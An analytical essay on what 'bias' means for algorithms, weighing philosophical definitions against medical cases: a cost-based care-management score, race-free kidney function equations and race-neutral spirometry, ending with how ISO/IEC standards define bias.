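Harmless biases are harder for Kelly to explain. A statistician who accepts a little bias to reduce the total error is following good practice, so the ward estimate doesn't clearly violate any genuine norm. Kelly answers that "bias" also has a sense that implies no criticism, as when people call a coin biased. Such a coin breaks a symmetry that matters in the context, because heads and tails aren't equally likely. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that distinguishing these two senses doesn't protect the account from counterexamples. Even if it does, the account hasn't fully united the two uses of the word if the ward estimate is biased in one sense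 and the clinic in another.

Johnson favours a definition of bias that implies no criticism. Evidence rarely settles a question, so any thinker or machine needs something to guide it from the evidence to one of the many conclusions that fit. Johnson calls whatever provides this guidance a bias. Human vision, for example, interprets shading as if light came from above, so a flat circle with the right shading looks like a bump. The inductive bias of a learning system is another example.

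Social biases work in the same way on this account. Johnson imagines three evaluators who reject Mary's application to study mathematics. Mr T believes that women are worse at abstract thought. Ms O sincerely believes in equality but feels, for reasons she can't explain, that Mary is unsuitable. MatGPT is a program trained on records of successful mathematicians, most of them men. All three go from "woman" to "unsuitable", but by different routes. Removing a bias in one form can therefore leave it intact in another. For example, someone could argue Mr T out of his belief without changing Ms O's feeling.

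A fourth evaluator, Dr R, uses only test scores and never learns an applicant's sex. Johnson argues that this method may still be biased against women if unequal access to test preparation explains both their lower scores and the method's tendency to exclude them. The clinic's predictions might be biased in the same way if discrimination explains why some neighbourhoods have no buses. But Johnson's account counts every successful learner as biased, so it needs a separate theory of which biases are bad. Johnson accepts this and thinks Kelly's norms can help supply one. The account also fits inferences better than decisions, and the clinic's harm comes from its decision to double-book.

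Building on Kelly's remarks about symmetry, Waters and Honenberger define bias generally as the violation of a symmetry standard relevant in the context. They divide most biases in AI into three kinds. An error bias is a mismatch between a model and what it represents. An inequality bias is a difference in how a system treats people or data from different groups. A process bias is a mismatch between the way a system reasons and an ideal way of reasoning. A system can have more than one of these, and each can be desirable or undesirable. For example, sending more medical resources to patients at higher risk is unequal treatment that most people want.

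| Definition of bias | Ward estimate | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from a standard | Biased relative to the true rate | Unbiased as a prediction, biased by a moral standard |
| Systematic departure from a genuine norm | Biased only in the sense that implies no criticism | Biased if a genuine norm forbids this distribution of waiting |
| Whatever settles a question the evidence leaves open | Biased, because it assumes a rate of 15% | Biased, but so is every model that learns from data |
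| Violation of a relevant symmetry | Biased, because the average estimate differs from the true rate | Biased if equal waiting is the relevant symmetry |

The symmetry account fits ordinary speech well in one respect. If a clinic double-booked every patient and made them all wait three hours, people would complain of bad care, but they wouldn't call it bias. However, the account applies the idea of symmetry very broadly. If a mismatch between an estimate and the truth counts as a broken symmetry, so should a mismatch between a burglar's conduct and the law, and Waters and Honenberger's objection to Danks and London then applies to their own account too.

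Symmetry doesn't settle the clinic case either. The clinic treats patients with the same predicted risk alike, which preserves one symmetry, but patients from different neighbourhoods wait for different lengths of time, which breaks another. Deciding which symmetry matters is a moral judgement. All the definitions can cover both test cases, but none implies that the clinic acts unjustly without an added moral premise.

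### Charges of bias as moral demands

A neutral definition also has to compete with what people hear. Muralidharan and colleagues, in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that listeners would go on treating "biased" as an accusation even if experts meant it only as a description. They also fear that a word without its sting would weaken the social norm against discrimination. They keep the moral sense for public debate and ask when people are entitled to use it. Their argument runs as follows:

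1. Descriptive bias, or unequal accuracy between groups, doesn't imply normative bias, in which the unequal accuracy makes it wrong in at least one respect to use the algorithm on everyone.
2. To call an algorithm biased in the normative sense is to demand that somebody do something about it.
3. People who exercise power over others, or try to, may make a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it.
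4. Most definitions of algorithmic bias assume that inequality is unjust in itself, and that anyone whose actions add to an unjust social structure acts wrongly. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.
5. So people who are exercising or seeking power shouldn't make charges of bias that depend on these assumptions.

The third premise applies to laws, official guidelines, ethics committees and activism, and even to cornering a technology executive in a restaurant to berate her about her company's algorithm. It doesn't apply to a philosophy class, or to an executive who decides that her company's algorithm is too biased to use. Muralidharan and colleagues defend the premise by appealing to moral equality. If the other person would agree after reasoning better or learning a missing fact, whoever makes the demand is reminding her of reasons she already has. But if she could reason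 perfectly and still disagree, they are only pushing her around.

Their example for the fourth premise is Taylor Swift. Her success may be partly due to prejudices about race, sexuality and looks, and each ticket she sells adds to the resulting inequality. Perhaps the state should tax her more, but it is hard to believe that she does wrong by selling tickets.

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm is biased against a group, in the sense suited to public debate, if and only if it meets three conditions:

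- It is less accurate for that group than for others.
- Its use violates distributive justice according to the most permissive of the reasonable standards.
- Nobody could reasonably deny that the violation came about in a way that involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

The retinopathy algorithm that detects 97% of cases in the minority group doesn't meet these conditions, but the version that detects 89% does, because doctors who used it on that group would give care below the accepted standard.

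The requirement of unequal accuracy is still the weakest part of the definition, because it excludes the bank's accurate loan algorithm. "Less accurate" is also ambiguous. In the earlier example of two groups with different base rates, the model classifies 88% of Group 1 and 89% of Group 2 correctly, but its alerts are much more reliable in Group 1, so it could be called less accurate for either group.

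The choice of target raises the same difficulty. Muralidharan and colleagues mention rules that require voters to show photo identification in places where some groups have less access to it, and say that such rules can seem objectionable even when the intentions are good. Such a check may be equally accurate for everyone at determining who has identification, but less accurate for the disadvantaged group at determining who is entitled to vote. Whether the accuracy condition holds depends on which of these is the target, and choosing the target already involves a view about what the rule should do. The summary in their introduction doesn't mention accuracy. It counts an algorithm as biased if nobody could reasonably deny that its use would wrongly create or deepen an unjust inequality. This version is better because it can apply to an algorithm whose predictions are accurate but whose effects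 are unjust.

Another worry is that when reasonable theories conflict, the least demanding one always sets the standard for bias. Muralidharan and colleagues accept this, and acknowledge that many people will find it implausible. If libertarianism is reasonable and permits almost any distribution, hardly any algorithm would count as biased.

They reply that few disagreements are reasonable in their sense. Both sides must be rational and adequately motivated by morality, have equally good evidence, and still disagree after reasoning flawlessly. They think people could not reasonably disagree in this sense about some vaccine mandates, because even a libertarian should accept limits on people who put others in serious danger. They also argue that libertarianism is mainly a theory of when force is justified, so a libertarian can oppose laws against private discrimination and still think discrimination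 is wrong and deserves social pressure. A hiring program that rejects Black applicants and accepts equally qualified white ones would therefore count as biased.

These replies work well for open discrimination. They are less convincing for indirect harm, where Muralidharan and colleagues have to rely on particular facts, such as whether the advantaged group owes some of its wealth to past force, or whether the state is distributing tax money. The argument also restrains people who complain about an algorithm more than those who install it, because the algorithm stays in use if neither side can justify its demand to everyone. Yet a hospital that screens patients with an algorithm is also exercising power, and some patients could reasonably object to its choice.

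The third premise may fail its own test, because careful people disagree about whether a moral demand has to be acceptable to every reasonable person, and telling campaigners to stop saying "biased" is itself a demand. The argument is more convincing as advice about which word to use. A campaigner who can't show that everyone must accept the charge of bias can still publish the difference in sensitivity and argue openly for the principle that would make that difference wrong.

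### What measurement leaves out

In *Bias in the Machine?*, Arriagada-Bruneau (2026) thinks that debates about AI already rely too heavily on the idea of bias. She calls a view of fairness "bias-centric" if it treats bias as the main or only sign that a system is unfair. Developers who hold this view compare a statistic across groups, adjust the model until the difference disappears, and conclude that the system is fair. They don't have to consider who chose the model's purpose, whether the people it affects can challenge it, or whether the institution should be using it at all. Over time, people come to see only what a computer can calculate as an ethical problem.

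She attributes this to an "isolationist problem", the habit of treating bias as a separate defect inside a dataset or a model. People with this habit look for causes only in the software, consult only technical experts, and leave the surrounding institution unchanged. Her main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether police will arrest someone again. Rearrest depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. If policing is racially unequal, a more accurate model may simply be better at predicting whom the police will pay attention to, and adjusting its error rates would not reveal this.

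Arriagada-Bruneau therefore proposes managing bias instead of mitigating it. Mitigation aims to bring bias below some threshold, after which the developers can release the system. Management continues for as long as anyone uses the system, and has three parts. Contextualisation means finding out how institutions produced the data before treating the data as statistics. Institutionalisation means giving responsibility to bodies that can make decisions, and giving users and affected people a procedure for raising concerns. Iteration means monitoring the system's effects as it changes the setting it works in, and being able to withdraw it.

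This still leaves an engineer with plenty to do. Arriagada-Bruneau describes the role as partly translation, in which engineers explain the model's behaviour to people without technical training and turn those people's concerns into design requirements and things to monitor. For the sepsis model, an engineer might record how the label depends on clinicians' orders, and ask nurses and infection specialists which patients get those orders late. Once the model was in use, the engineer could check whether some wards mute its alerts and whether treatment times improve for only some patients. Technical methods such as reweighting the data or adding a fairness constraint would remain useful, but the engineer would judge them by whether they reduced harm to patients as well as whether they narrowed a statistical gap. The engineer wouldn't have to end injustice in society or decide alone what fairness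 requires.

Arriagada-Bruneau is right that a fairness metric can't establish that a system is fair. Danks and London's account is consistent with this, since they also think that responses to bias depend on values and the wider setting. Her use of "bias" is less clear. She warns against confusing it with unfairness, but then uses it for a broad social condition that includes structural inequality, and says that nobody can eliminate it. That claim is plausible for a score that reflects decades of unequal policing, but less helpful for an oximeter, where a light source with a narrower band might remove much of the error.

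Management also needs measurement and standards. Arriagada-Bruneau says that an institution should be able to withdraw a system that keeps deepening inequity despite repeated changes. To know when a system has reached that point, the institution would have to measure its effects on different groups and decide how much harm is too much. Her proposal gives more people a say in that decision and requires them to revisit it, but it doesn't set a threshold.

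### Whether algorithms themselves can be biased

Some computer scientists also look for bias inside the system, but only in the data. In June 2020 people shared an image in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had rendered Barack Obama as a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that the same program, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, notes that participants in the heated argument that followed had very different ideas of what "bias" meant. He also warns that blaming the data can lead people to treat the social causes of a problem as someone else's responsibility.

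*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) points out a problem with the stronger claim that algorithms can't be biased at all because they are mathematics. It quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that learning algorithms can't be racist or sexist any more than the formula y = ax + b can. But many AI researchers, the paper notes, also believe that the human mind is an algorithm, and together these beliefs imply that people can't be biased either, which is absurd. This isn't a problem for anyone who denies that people are algorithms, but it does show that "bias" needs a more exact meaning. The paper suggests that a general learning algorithm has no societal bias before it receives data. It still has an inductive bias, which may suit some data better than others.

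Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that algorithms themselves can be biased in the moral sense too. The title comes from a slogan British students shouted in 2020, after the government cancelled their final school exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to adjust the grades their teachers had given them. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, none of its students could get one, however good their own record. Grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. The fault was in how the model used a school's history to judge individual students, and collecting more data wouldn't have helped because the data already included every school's past results.

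The dispute depends partly on what "algorithm" means. It can mean pure mathematics, or a whole system that includes the organisation using it. Stinson uses it for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task. Alphabetical order isn't biased as an abstract sequence, and it is a fair way to divide people between registration desks that offer the same service, but it can be unfair as a way to hand out something scarce. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes alphabetically, then couldn't hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for their classes to start. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the unequal wait.

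The goal that developers set for an algorithm can have similar effects. Stinson describes k-means, a standard method for sorting data into a chosen number of clusters, each with its own centre. Its goal is to keep the data close to the centres overall. If one group is large and spread out and another is small and far away, k-means may place every centre within the large group. Researchers have designed a fairer version by changing the goal.

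Suppose a health service has two mobile clinics for 100 patients who live along one road. Of these, 48 live at the west end of a town, 48 live 10 kilometres away at its east end, and four live in a village 20 kilometres further east. A program that minimises the total distance from patients to their nearest clinic will put one clinic at each end of the town. The total is then 80 kilometres, all of it travelled by the villagers. Moving one clinic to the village would raise the total to 480 kilometres. The program has complete and accurate data, and the disadvantage to the villagers comes entirely from its goal.

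This refutes the claim that only data can cause a disparity, but it doesn't prove that the program is morally biased. Serving the village would add 480 kilometres of travel for people in the town, and a planner could reasonably decide that this is too much. Stinson argues that aiming for the best average result isn't neutral, because it tends to favour the majority. That is true, but a choice that isn't neutral can still be justified.

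Stinson also separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Tracing a bias to the data or the algorithm doesn't show that the people who collected the data were careless or that the algorithm's designers meant any harm. It is hard to say whether the Toronto school boards should have foreseen the delay. They could have avoided its uneven effect by assigning the children at random, without changing the data.

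## Medical cases where statistical and ethical verdicts disagree

Like the program that placed the mobile clinics, a risk score widely used in American hospitals disadvantaged some people because of its goal, but it did so on a far larger scale, and researchers could measure the effects. Two other American cases are harder to judge. Doctors removed race from the standard equations for kidney and lung function because they thought its use was biased. Removing it increased the statistical bias in the kidney equation, and in the lung case people disagree about what the true value would be.

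### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to identify who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

Outsiders can seldom see how such commercial tools work. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the inputs, scores and training goal of one of the most widely used tools. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. It was trained to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the following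 year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was a well-calibrated predictor of cost within both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

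The same scores were a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, demands from work and childcare, low trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a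 model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce the difference in spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many places this affected. They compared white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

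That figure measures the gap in illness, but it doesn't predict what better software would achieve. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which no software can know in advance. They also only replaced white patients with Black patients, so sick white patients below the threshold stayed there. A second experiment better shows what developers could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

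| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the models' ability to find expensive or ill patients changed much less. A developer who looked only at overall performance could easily have thought the three labels were interchangeable.

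Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random at the actual enrolment rates.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its own data and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

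### Illness, need or benefit

Whether the original score was statistically biased depends on what it was meant to estimate. It had little bias as an estimate of next year's cost, but it consistently underestimated illness in Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the fault as bias from the choice of label, meaning the difference between an ideal prediction, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of a model trained on what the records contain. This difference is a statistical error once someone has specified what the ideal model would predict. The reason to prefer illness to cost is the programme's purpose, which is to help people with complex health needs.

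Total cost is a poor target even for a health system that cares only about its budget. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice and a common one, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they did it. But the evidence suggests that these care programmes prevent emergencies without lowering overall costs, because spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Any savings have to come from avoidable costs, and the model trained on avoidable costs selected about 50% more Black patients than the one trained on total cost. Part of the complaint about using total cost therefore doesn't depend on any premise about racial justice.

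Choosing a replacement is harder. A count of chronic conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Need fits the programme's purpose better, because a patient with five well-controlled conditions may need less extra help than one whose diabetes is out of control. Capacity to benefit is different again, because it is how much better a patient would do in the programme than outside it. Health systems usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which lets them predict need instead of estimating the programme's effect on each person, which is harder.

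An invented example shows what depends on that assumption. A hospital has one place left and three candidates.

| | Chronic conditions | Expected cost next year | Expected emergency admissions outside the programme | Expected emergency admissions in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient awaiting a hip replacement | 2 | $40,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Patient with advanced heart and kidney failure | 5 | $30,000 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
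| Patient with uncontrolled diabetes | 3 | $9,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A model trained on cost would select the hip patient, who gains nothing from the programme, and one trained on illness would select the patient with heart and kidney failure, but the patient with diabetes would benefit most. Someone who gives strong priority to the worst off might still choose the sickest patient despite the smaller benefit, so even perfect knowledge of the benefits wouldn't settle who should get the place.

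In practice, the last two columns are very hard to fill in. Hospital records show how patients did with the care they received, not how they would have done with different care, so estimating benefit requires a trial or strong assumptions. Scoring patients by expected benefit can also reproduce an earlier disadvantage. A patient who can't leave work gains little from extra daytime appointments, so the model would rank her low, even though the hospital could offer her evening appointments.

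The moral case against the original score is still strong, because it doesn't depend on defining a precise target. Patients were competing for places, and Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get one, on nearly every measure of health the researchers tried. Patients who had received less care in the past were less likely to be offered more. This is enough to support a charge of discrimination based on harm. A charge of disrespect is weaker, since the manufacturer had followed its industry's usual practice and helped look for a remedy. That charge would have been much stronger if the manufacturer had seen the results and kept the old label.

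Recorded diagnoses can cause the same problem when they are used as labels. Paulus and Kent point out that doctors diagnose more thyroid and breast cancer in affluent communities, partly because they look for it more there. A model trained on these diagnoses could direct still more screening to those communities, and the extra cancers found would seem to confirm its predictions.

### The kidney equation

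The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Doctors express it in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size, and a value below 60 is one sign of chronic kidney disease. Researchers can measure GFR by giving someone a tracer substance and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it. For most patients, laboratories instead estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. Researchers can check the estimate against a measured value, as they can with pulse oximetry.

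In earlier studies, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The standard 2009 equation therefore gave a higher GFR estimate to anyone recorded as Black. Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, that a choice between "Black" and "non-Black" ignores the diversity within each group, and that the practice might contribute to racism in medicine. Some hospitals responded by dropping the race term from the equation.

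*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) tested both this shortcut and the alternative of refitting the whole equation without race. It compared the estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 adults from 12 studies, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in each group. A plus sign means the estimate was too high.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap |
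|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, with the race term left out | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted again without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

Replacing the 2009 equation with the 2021 one increased statistical bias. The error for Black participants stayed almost the same size but changed direction. The error for everyone else grew from half a unit to nearly four, and the gap between the two groups' errors more than doubled.

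The direction of the error in each group is less certain than the gap between the groups. Inker and colleagues repeated the comparison after adjusting for differences in how the studies had measured GFR. The 2009 equation then had no bias for Black participants and gave estimates that were too low for the others, but the gap stayed the same. They also varied the proportion of Black participants in the data they used to fit the new equation, from none to all. This shifted the error from one group to the other without narrowing the gap. The gap is therefore more or less fixed for an equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex, and how the error is split between the groups depends on who was in the data. In the data behind the 2021 equation, 31.5% of participants were Black.

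An error of a few units matters most near the diagnostic threshold, a GFR of 60. Suppose every patient's estimate is off by exactly the median for their group. A Black patient with a true GFR of 58 gets 61.7 from the 2009 equation, which could hide her kidney disease, and 54.4 from the 2021 equation, which would reveal it. But a Black patient with a true GFR of 62 gets 58.4 from the 2021 equation, and perhaps a diagnosis he shouldn't have. For a white patient with a true GFR of 58, the estimate rises from 58.5 to 61.9, so the 2021 equation could hide his disease.

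Supporters of the change can cite the first of these patients. Black Americans have a disproportionate share of kidney failure, and lower estimates could lead to earlier diagnosis and treatment. Laboratories using the new equation also don't have to assign each patient a race. Its errors are modest by the usual clinical standard, since at least 85% of its estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, as with the old equation.

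Opponents can point to the other two. Inker and colleagues warn that Black patients could miss treatments that doctors avoid when kidney function is low, while other patients could receive treatments that aren't safe for them. If a drug is unsafe below a GFR of 30, doctors might withhold it from a Black patient whose true GFR is 32 and give it to a white patient whose true GFR is 28.

Doctors use the same estimate to prioritise transplants and to set drug doses, so a lower estimate can bring a patient closer to a transplant but also lead to the wrong dose. Whether Black patients benefit overall from the new equation depends on how often each kind of decision arises and how much is at stake, and the median errors don't measure either.

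A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force compared the options on six attributes, including agreement with measured GFR, ease of implementation, consequences for care and patient-centredness. The task force could reasonably give up some accuracy to do better on the other attributes. But the new equation could be called less biased only in the moral sense, because it is more biased by the statistical definition.

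Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, looked for a replacement for race in equations that estimate kidney function. They measured GFR in 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black, then built new equations from part of this group and tested them on the rest. Equations without race underestimated GFR in Black participants by a median of 4.0 units. The median underestimate was 1.1 units with race and 1.3 with genetic ancestry instead.

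A common explanation for the difference in creatinine is that Black people have more muscle on average. Hsu and colleagues tested this by adjusting for body composition and creatinine in the urine. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8% higher than others, and the adjustment reduced this difference only to 8.7%. Race therefore still helped predict GFR after the most obvious physical measurements were included. This doesn't prove a genetic cause, because African ancestry in the United States is also associated with where people live, what they eat and how others treat them.

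The most useful result came from a different blood test, which measures cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter. At a given GFR, cystatin C levels did not differ between Black and non-Black participants. An equation based on cystatin C, age and sex underestimated GFR by only 0.3 units for Black participants and was about as accurate for them as the creatinine equation with race. Inker and colleagues likewise found smaller gaps between the groups when they combined the two blood tests. Laboratories that measure cystatin C can therefore largely avoid choosing between statistical bias and the use of race, although many would need a faster and cheaper way to run the test.

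Later reviews mostly support this conclusion. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, notes that accurate race-free equations have proved hard to develop and that both research groups saw promise in cystatin C. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, adds that the studies behind the new equations typically left out people with cancer. The equations' accuracy is less certain for these patients, which matters because many cancer drugs need careful dosing.

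*CYSTATIN C*, a review about patients with diabetes, reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black people, because they make up a smaller share of the population in Europe. The federation also recommends wider use of cystatin C. Without those separate values, the 2009 equation underestimated GFR by 7.1 units in Inker and colleagues' Black participants. The error may be smaller in Europe, since some research suggests that African Europeans need less adjustment than African Americans. That difference, if real, is also a reason to doubt that "Black" means the same thing in an equation everywhere.

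### Lung function without race

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, in total and in the first second. Doctors interpret the reading by dividing it by the value expected in a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex, height and, until recently, race. Everyone in the dispute over spirometry accepts that the machine measures accurately, but they disagree about the expected value.

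In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group of researchers, published widely used equations that predicted lower lung function for Black and Asian people than for white people. Its 2022 race-neutral equations use the same data and are in effect a weighted average across the groups. The American Thoracic Society recommended the new equations in April 2023, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*.

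If the target is the average lung function of apparently healthy people in the same racial group, the old equations were designed to be unbiased, and the new ones predict values that are too high for Black people. Another possible target is the lung function a person would have had without harmful conditions. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which draws on cases from the US veterans' health service, considers childhood pollution and poor nutrition more plausible causes of the group difference than anything innate. Many of the volunteers who supplied the "healthy" values may have had slight, undetected lung damage. If this was more common among Black volunteers, the old equations treated the damage as normal. No tracer or blood sample can measure this second target, so measurement can't settle the dispute as it can for a kidney equation.

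Researchers have instead compared how well each set of equations predicts what happens to patients, and found little difference for breathlessness, hospital admissions, new lung disease or death. For death, for instance, the usual test measures how often a person who died had a lower result than a person who didn't. Switching equations changes that frequency by about one percentage point at most. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* likewise found no advantage in using race to model breathlessness or the condition of the lungs on CT scans.

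This is good evidence that doctors lose little by leaving race out, but weaker evidence that the new equations put the line between normal and abnormal in the right place. The test depends only on the order of patients' results, which hardly changes because the switch lowers Black patients' results more or less together. For most of these problems, the new equations at the usual cut-off flag more of the Black patients who have or develop them, and also more of those who don't. The reverse happens for white and Hispanic patients.

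Applying the new equations to the about 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete the test would change whether 12.5 million of them are classified as having impaired breathing. It would also change the severity grades of 2.05 million people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), 8.16 million ratings of medical impairment, 2.28 million people's eligibility to work as firefighters, and the disability payments of 413,000 veterans. The table gives some of the projected net changes.

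| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing impairment without blocked airways | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Most of the people in the firefighting row will never apply for the job, so the real number of careers lost and gained is far smaller. The direction of each effect is still clear, and the effects don't all favour the same people.

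A Black veteran applying to a fire service might be able to blow out 2.5 litres in the first second, with no sign of blocked airways. If the old equation predicts 3.4 litres for her and the new one predicts 3.7, her result drops from 74% to 68% of the predicted value, although her lungs have not changed. Under the veterans' rules, the lower percentage would raise her disability rating for lung function from 10% to 30% and increase her payments. It would also disqualify her under the firefighters' standard, which requires at least 70%.

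A diagnosis can lead to earlier care, but surgeons who interpreted lung-function results with race-neutral equations were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. That would spare some patients an operation that was too dangerous for them, but others would miss a possible cure.

Studies of patients referred for lung testing found shifts in the same direction. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the number of Black patients classified as having restriction, meaning abnormally small lung volumes, rose by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports fewer normal results for Black patients and more for white and Hispanic patients at a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor patients. The race in that hospital's records was sometimes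 the technician's guess, which under the old equations could determine whether a patient was classified as having lung disease.

By 2025, discussion had turned to people the old equations might already have harmed. In the New England Journal of Medicine that year, Khazanchi and colleagues called for remedies for patients whose disability ratings or workers' compensation may have been too low, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments*. Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco had already switched to the race-neutral equation, and other health systems were doing the same.

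The strength of the claim to back payment depends on how many of the newly detected impairments are real, which nobody can measure. If they are real, the old equations denied workers money for injured lungs, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't have it now. If many are false positives, the claim has to rest on the respectable moral argument that it is unfair to hold Black workers to a different standard from white workers with the same lung function. White veterans who would lose payments could also object that their lungs have not improved. A government could reasonably raise the payments that were too low without cutting anyone else's.

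### Race as an input

Much of the public argument about these cases is about whether a medical formula should include race at all. Paulus and Kent describe two principles in discrimination law that give different answers. Anticlassification aims to protect individuals from biased choices by decision-makers, and people often take it to forbid the use of race. Antisubordination aims to end inequality of status between groups, which may require considering race.

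The cost score did not use race, yet it gave sicker Black patients lower priority than healthier white ones. Adding race would probably not have helped, because the score's predictions of cost were already about right for both groups. The 2021 kidney equation also leaves out race, and its errors differ more between the groups than those of the equation it replaced. Checking whether an algorithm uses race is therefore a poor way to find either statistical bias or injustice.

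There are still serious arguments for including race in some formulas, especially those doctors use to set drug doses. When race adds information that the other inputs lack, removing it leaves the underlying difference in place and shifts the error onto some patients, as happened with the kidney equations.

The case against race terms is also partly about accuracy. A race term applies a group average to everyone in the group, including people whose parents belong to different groups and people whose race a technician guessed. The average may also reflect conditions that a society ought to change. Once it is built into an equation, doctors can come to see it as a biological fact and stop looking for the cause. This objection is strongest for lung function, where the old equations may have treated the effects of polluted air as normal for Black people. It is weaker for a kidney equation that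 researchers have checked against measured GFR, though the reason for the racial difference in creatinine remains largely unknown.

Both sides have reason to want a measurement that makes race unnecessary. Cystatin C comes close for kidney function. Lung function has no equivalent yet, but some decisions about it don't need an expected value. A fire service can directly test whether an applicant can climb stairs in heavy equipment, and a doctor who has a patient's earlier results can look for a decline from that patient's own level.

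## How laws, standards and practitioners define bias

Doctors changed the kidney and lung equations through their professional societies. A company that sells a clinical model, or a hospital that uses one, also has to deal with laws and technical standards on bias, which use the word differently. Some use it for any systematic difference between groups, and others for systematic errors. The main American rule for hospitals prohibits discrimination rather than bias. None of the five documents compared here sets a numerical threshold for an unacceptable difference.

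### Differences, errors and consequences

The broadest definition comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their technical report TR 24027, published in 2021, defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison with others. "Treatment" includes observations and predictions as well as decisions. This definition is close to what engineers mean by a group disparity, and it doesn't imply that anything is wrong. For example, a programme that invites only women for mammograms would count as biased. TR 24027 also describes several fairness metrics, including equalized odds and demographic parity, but as a technical report it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

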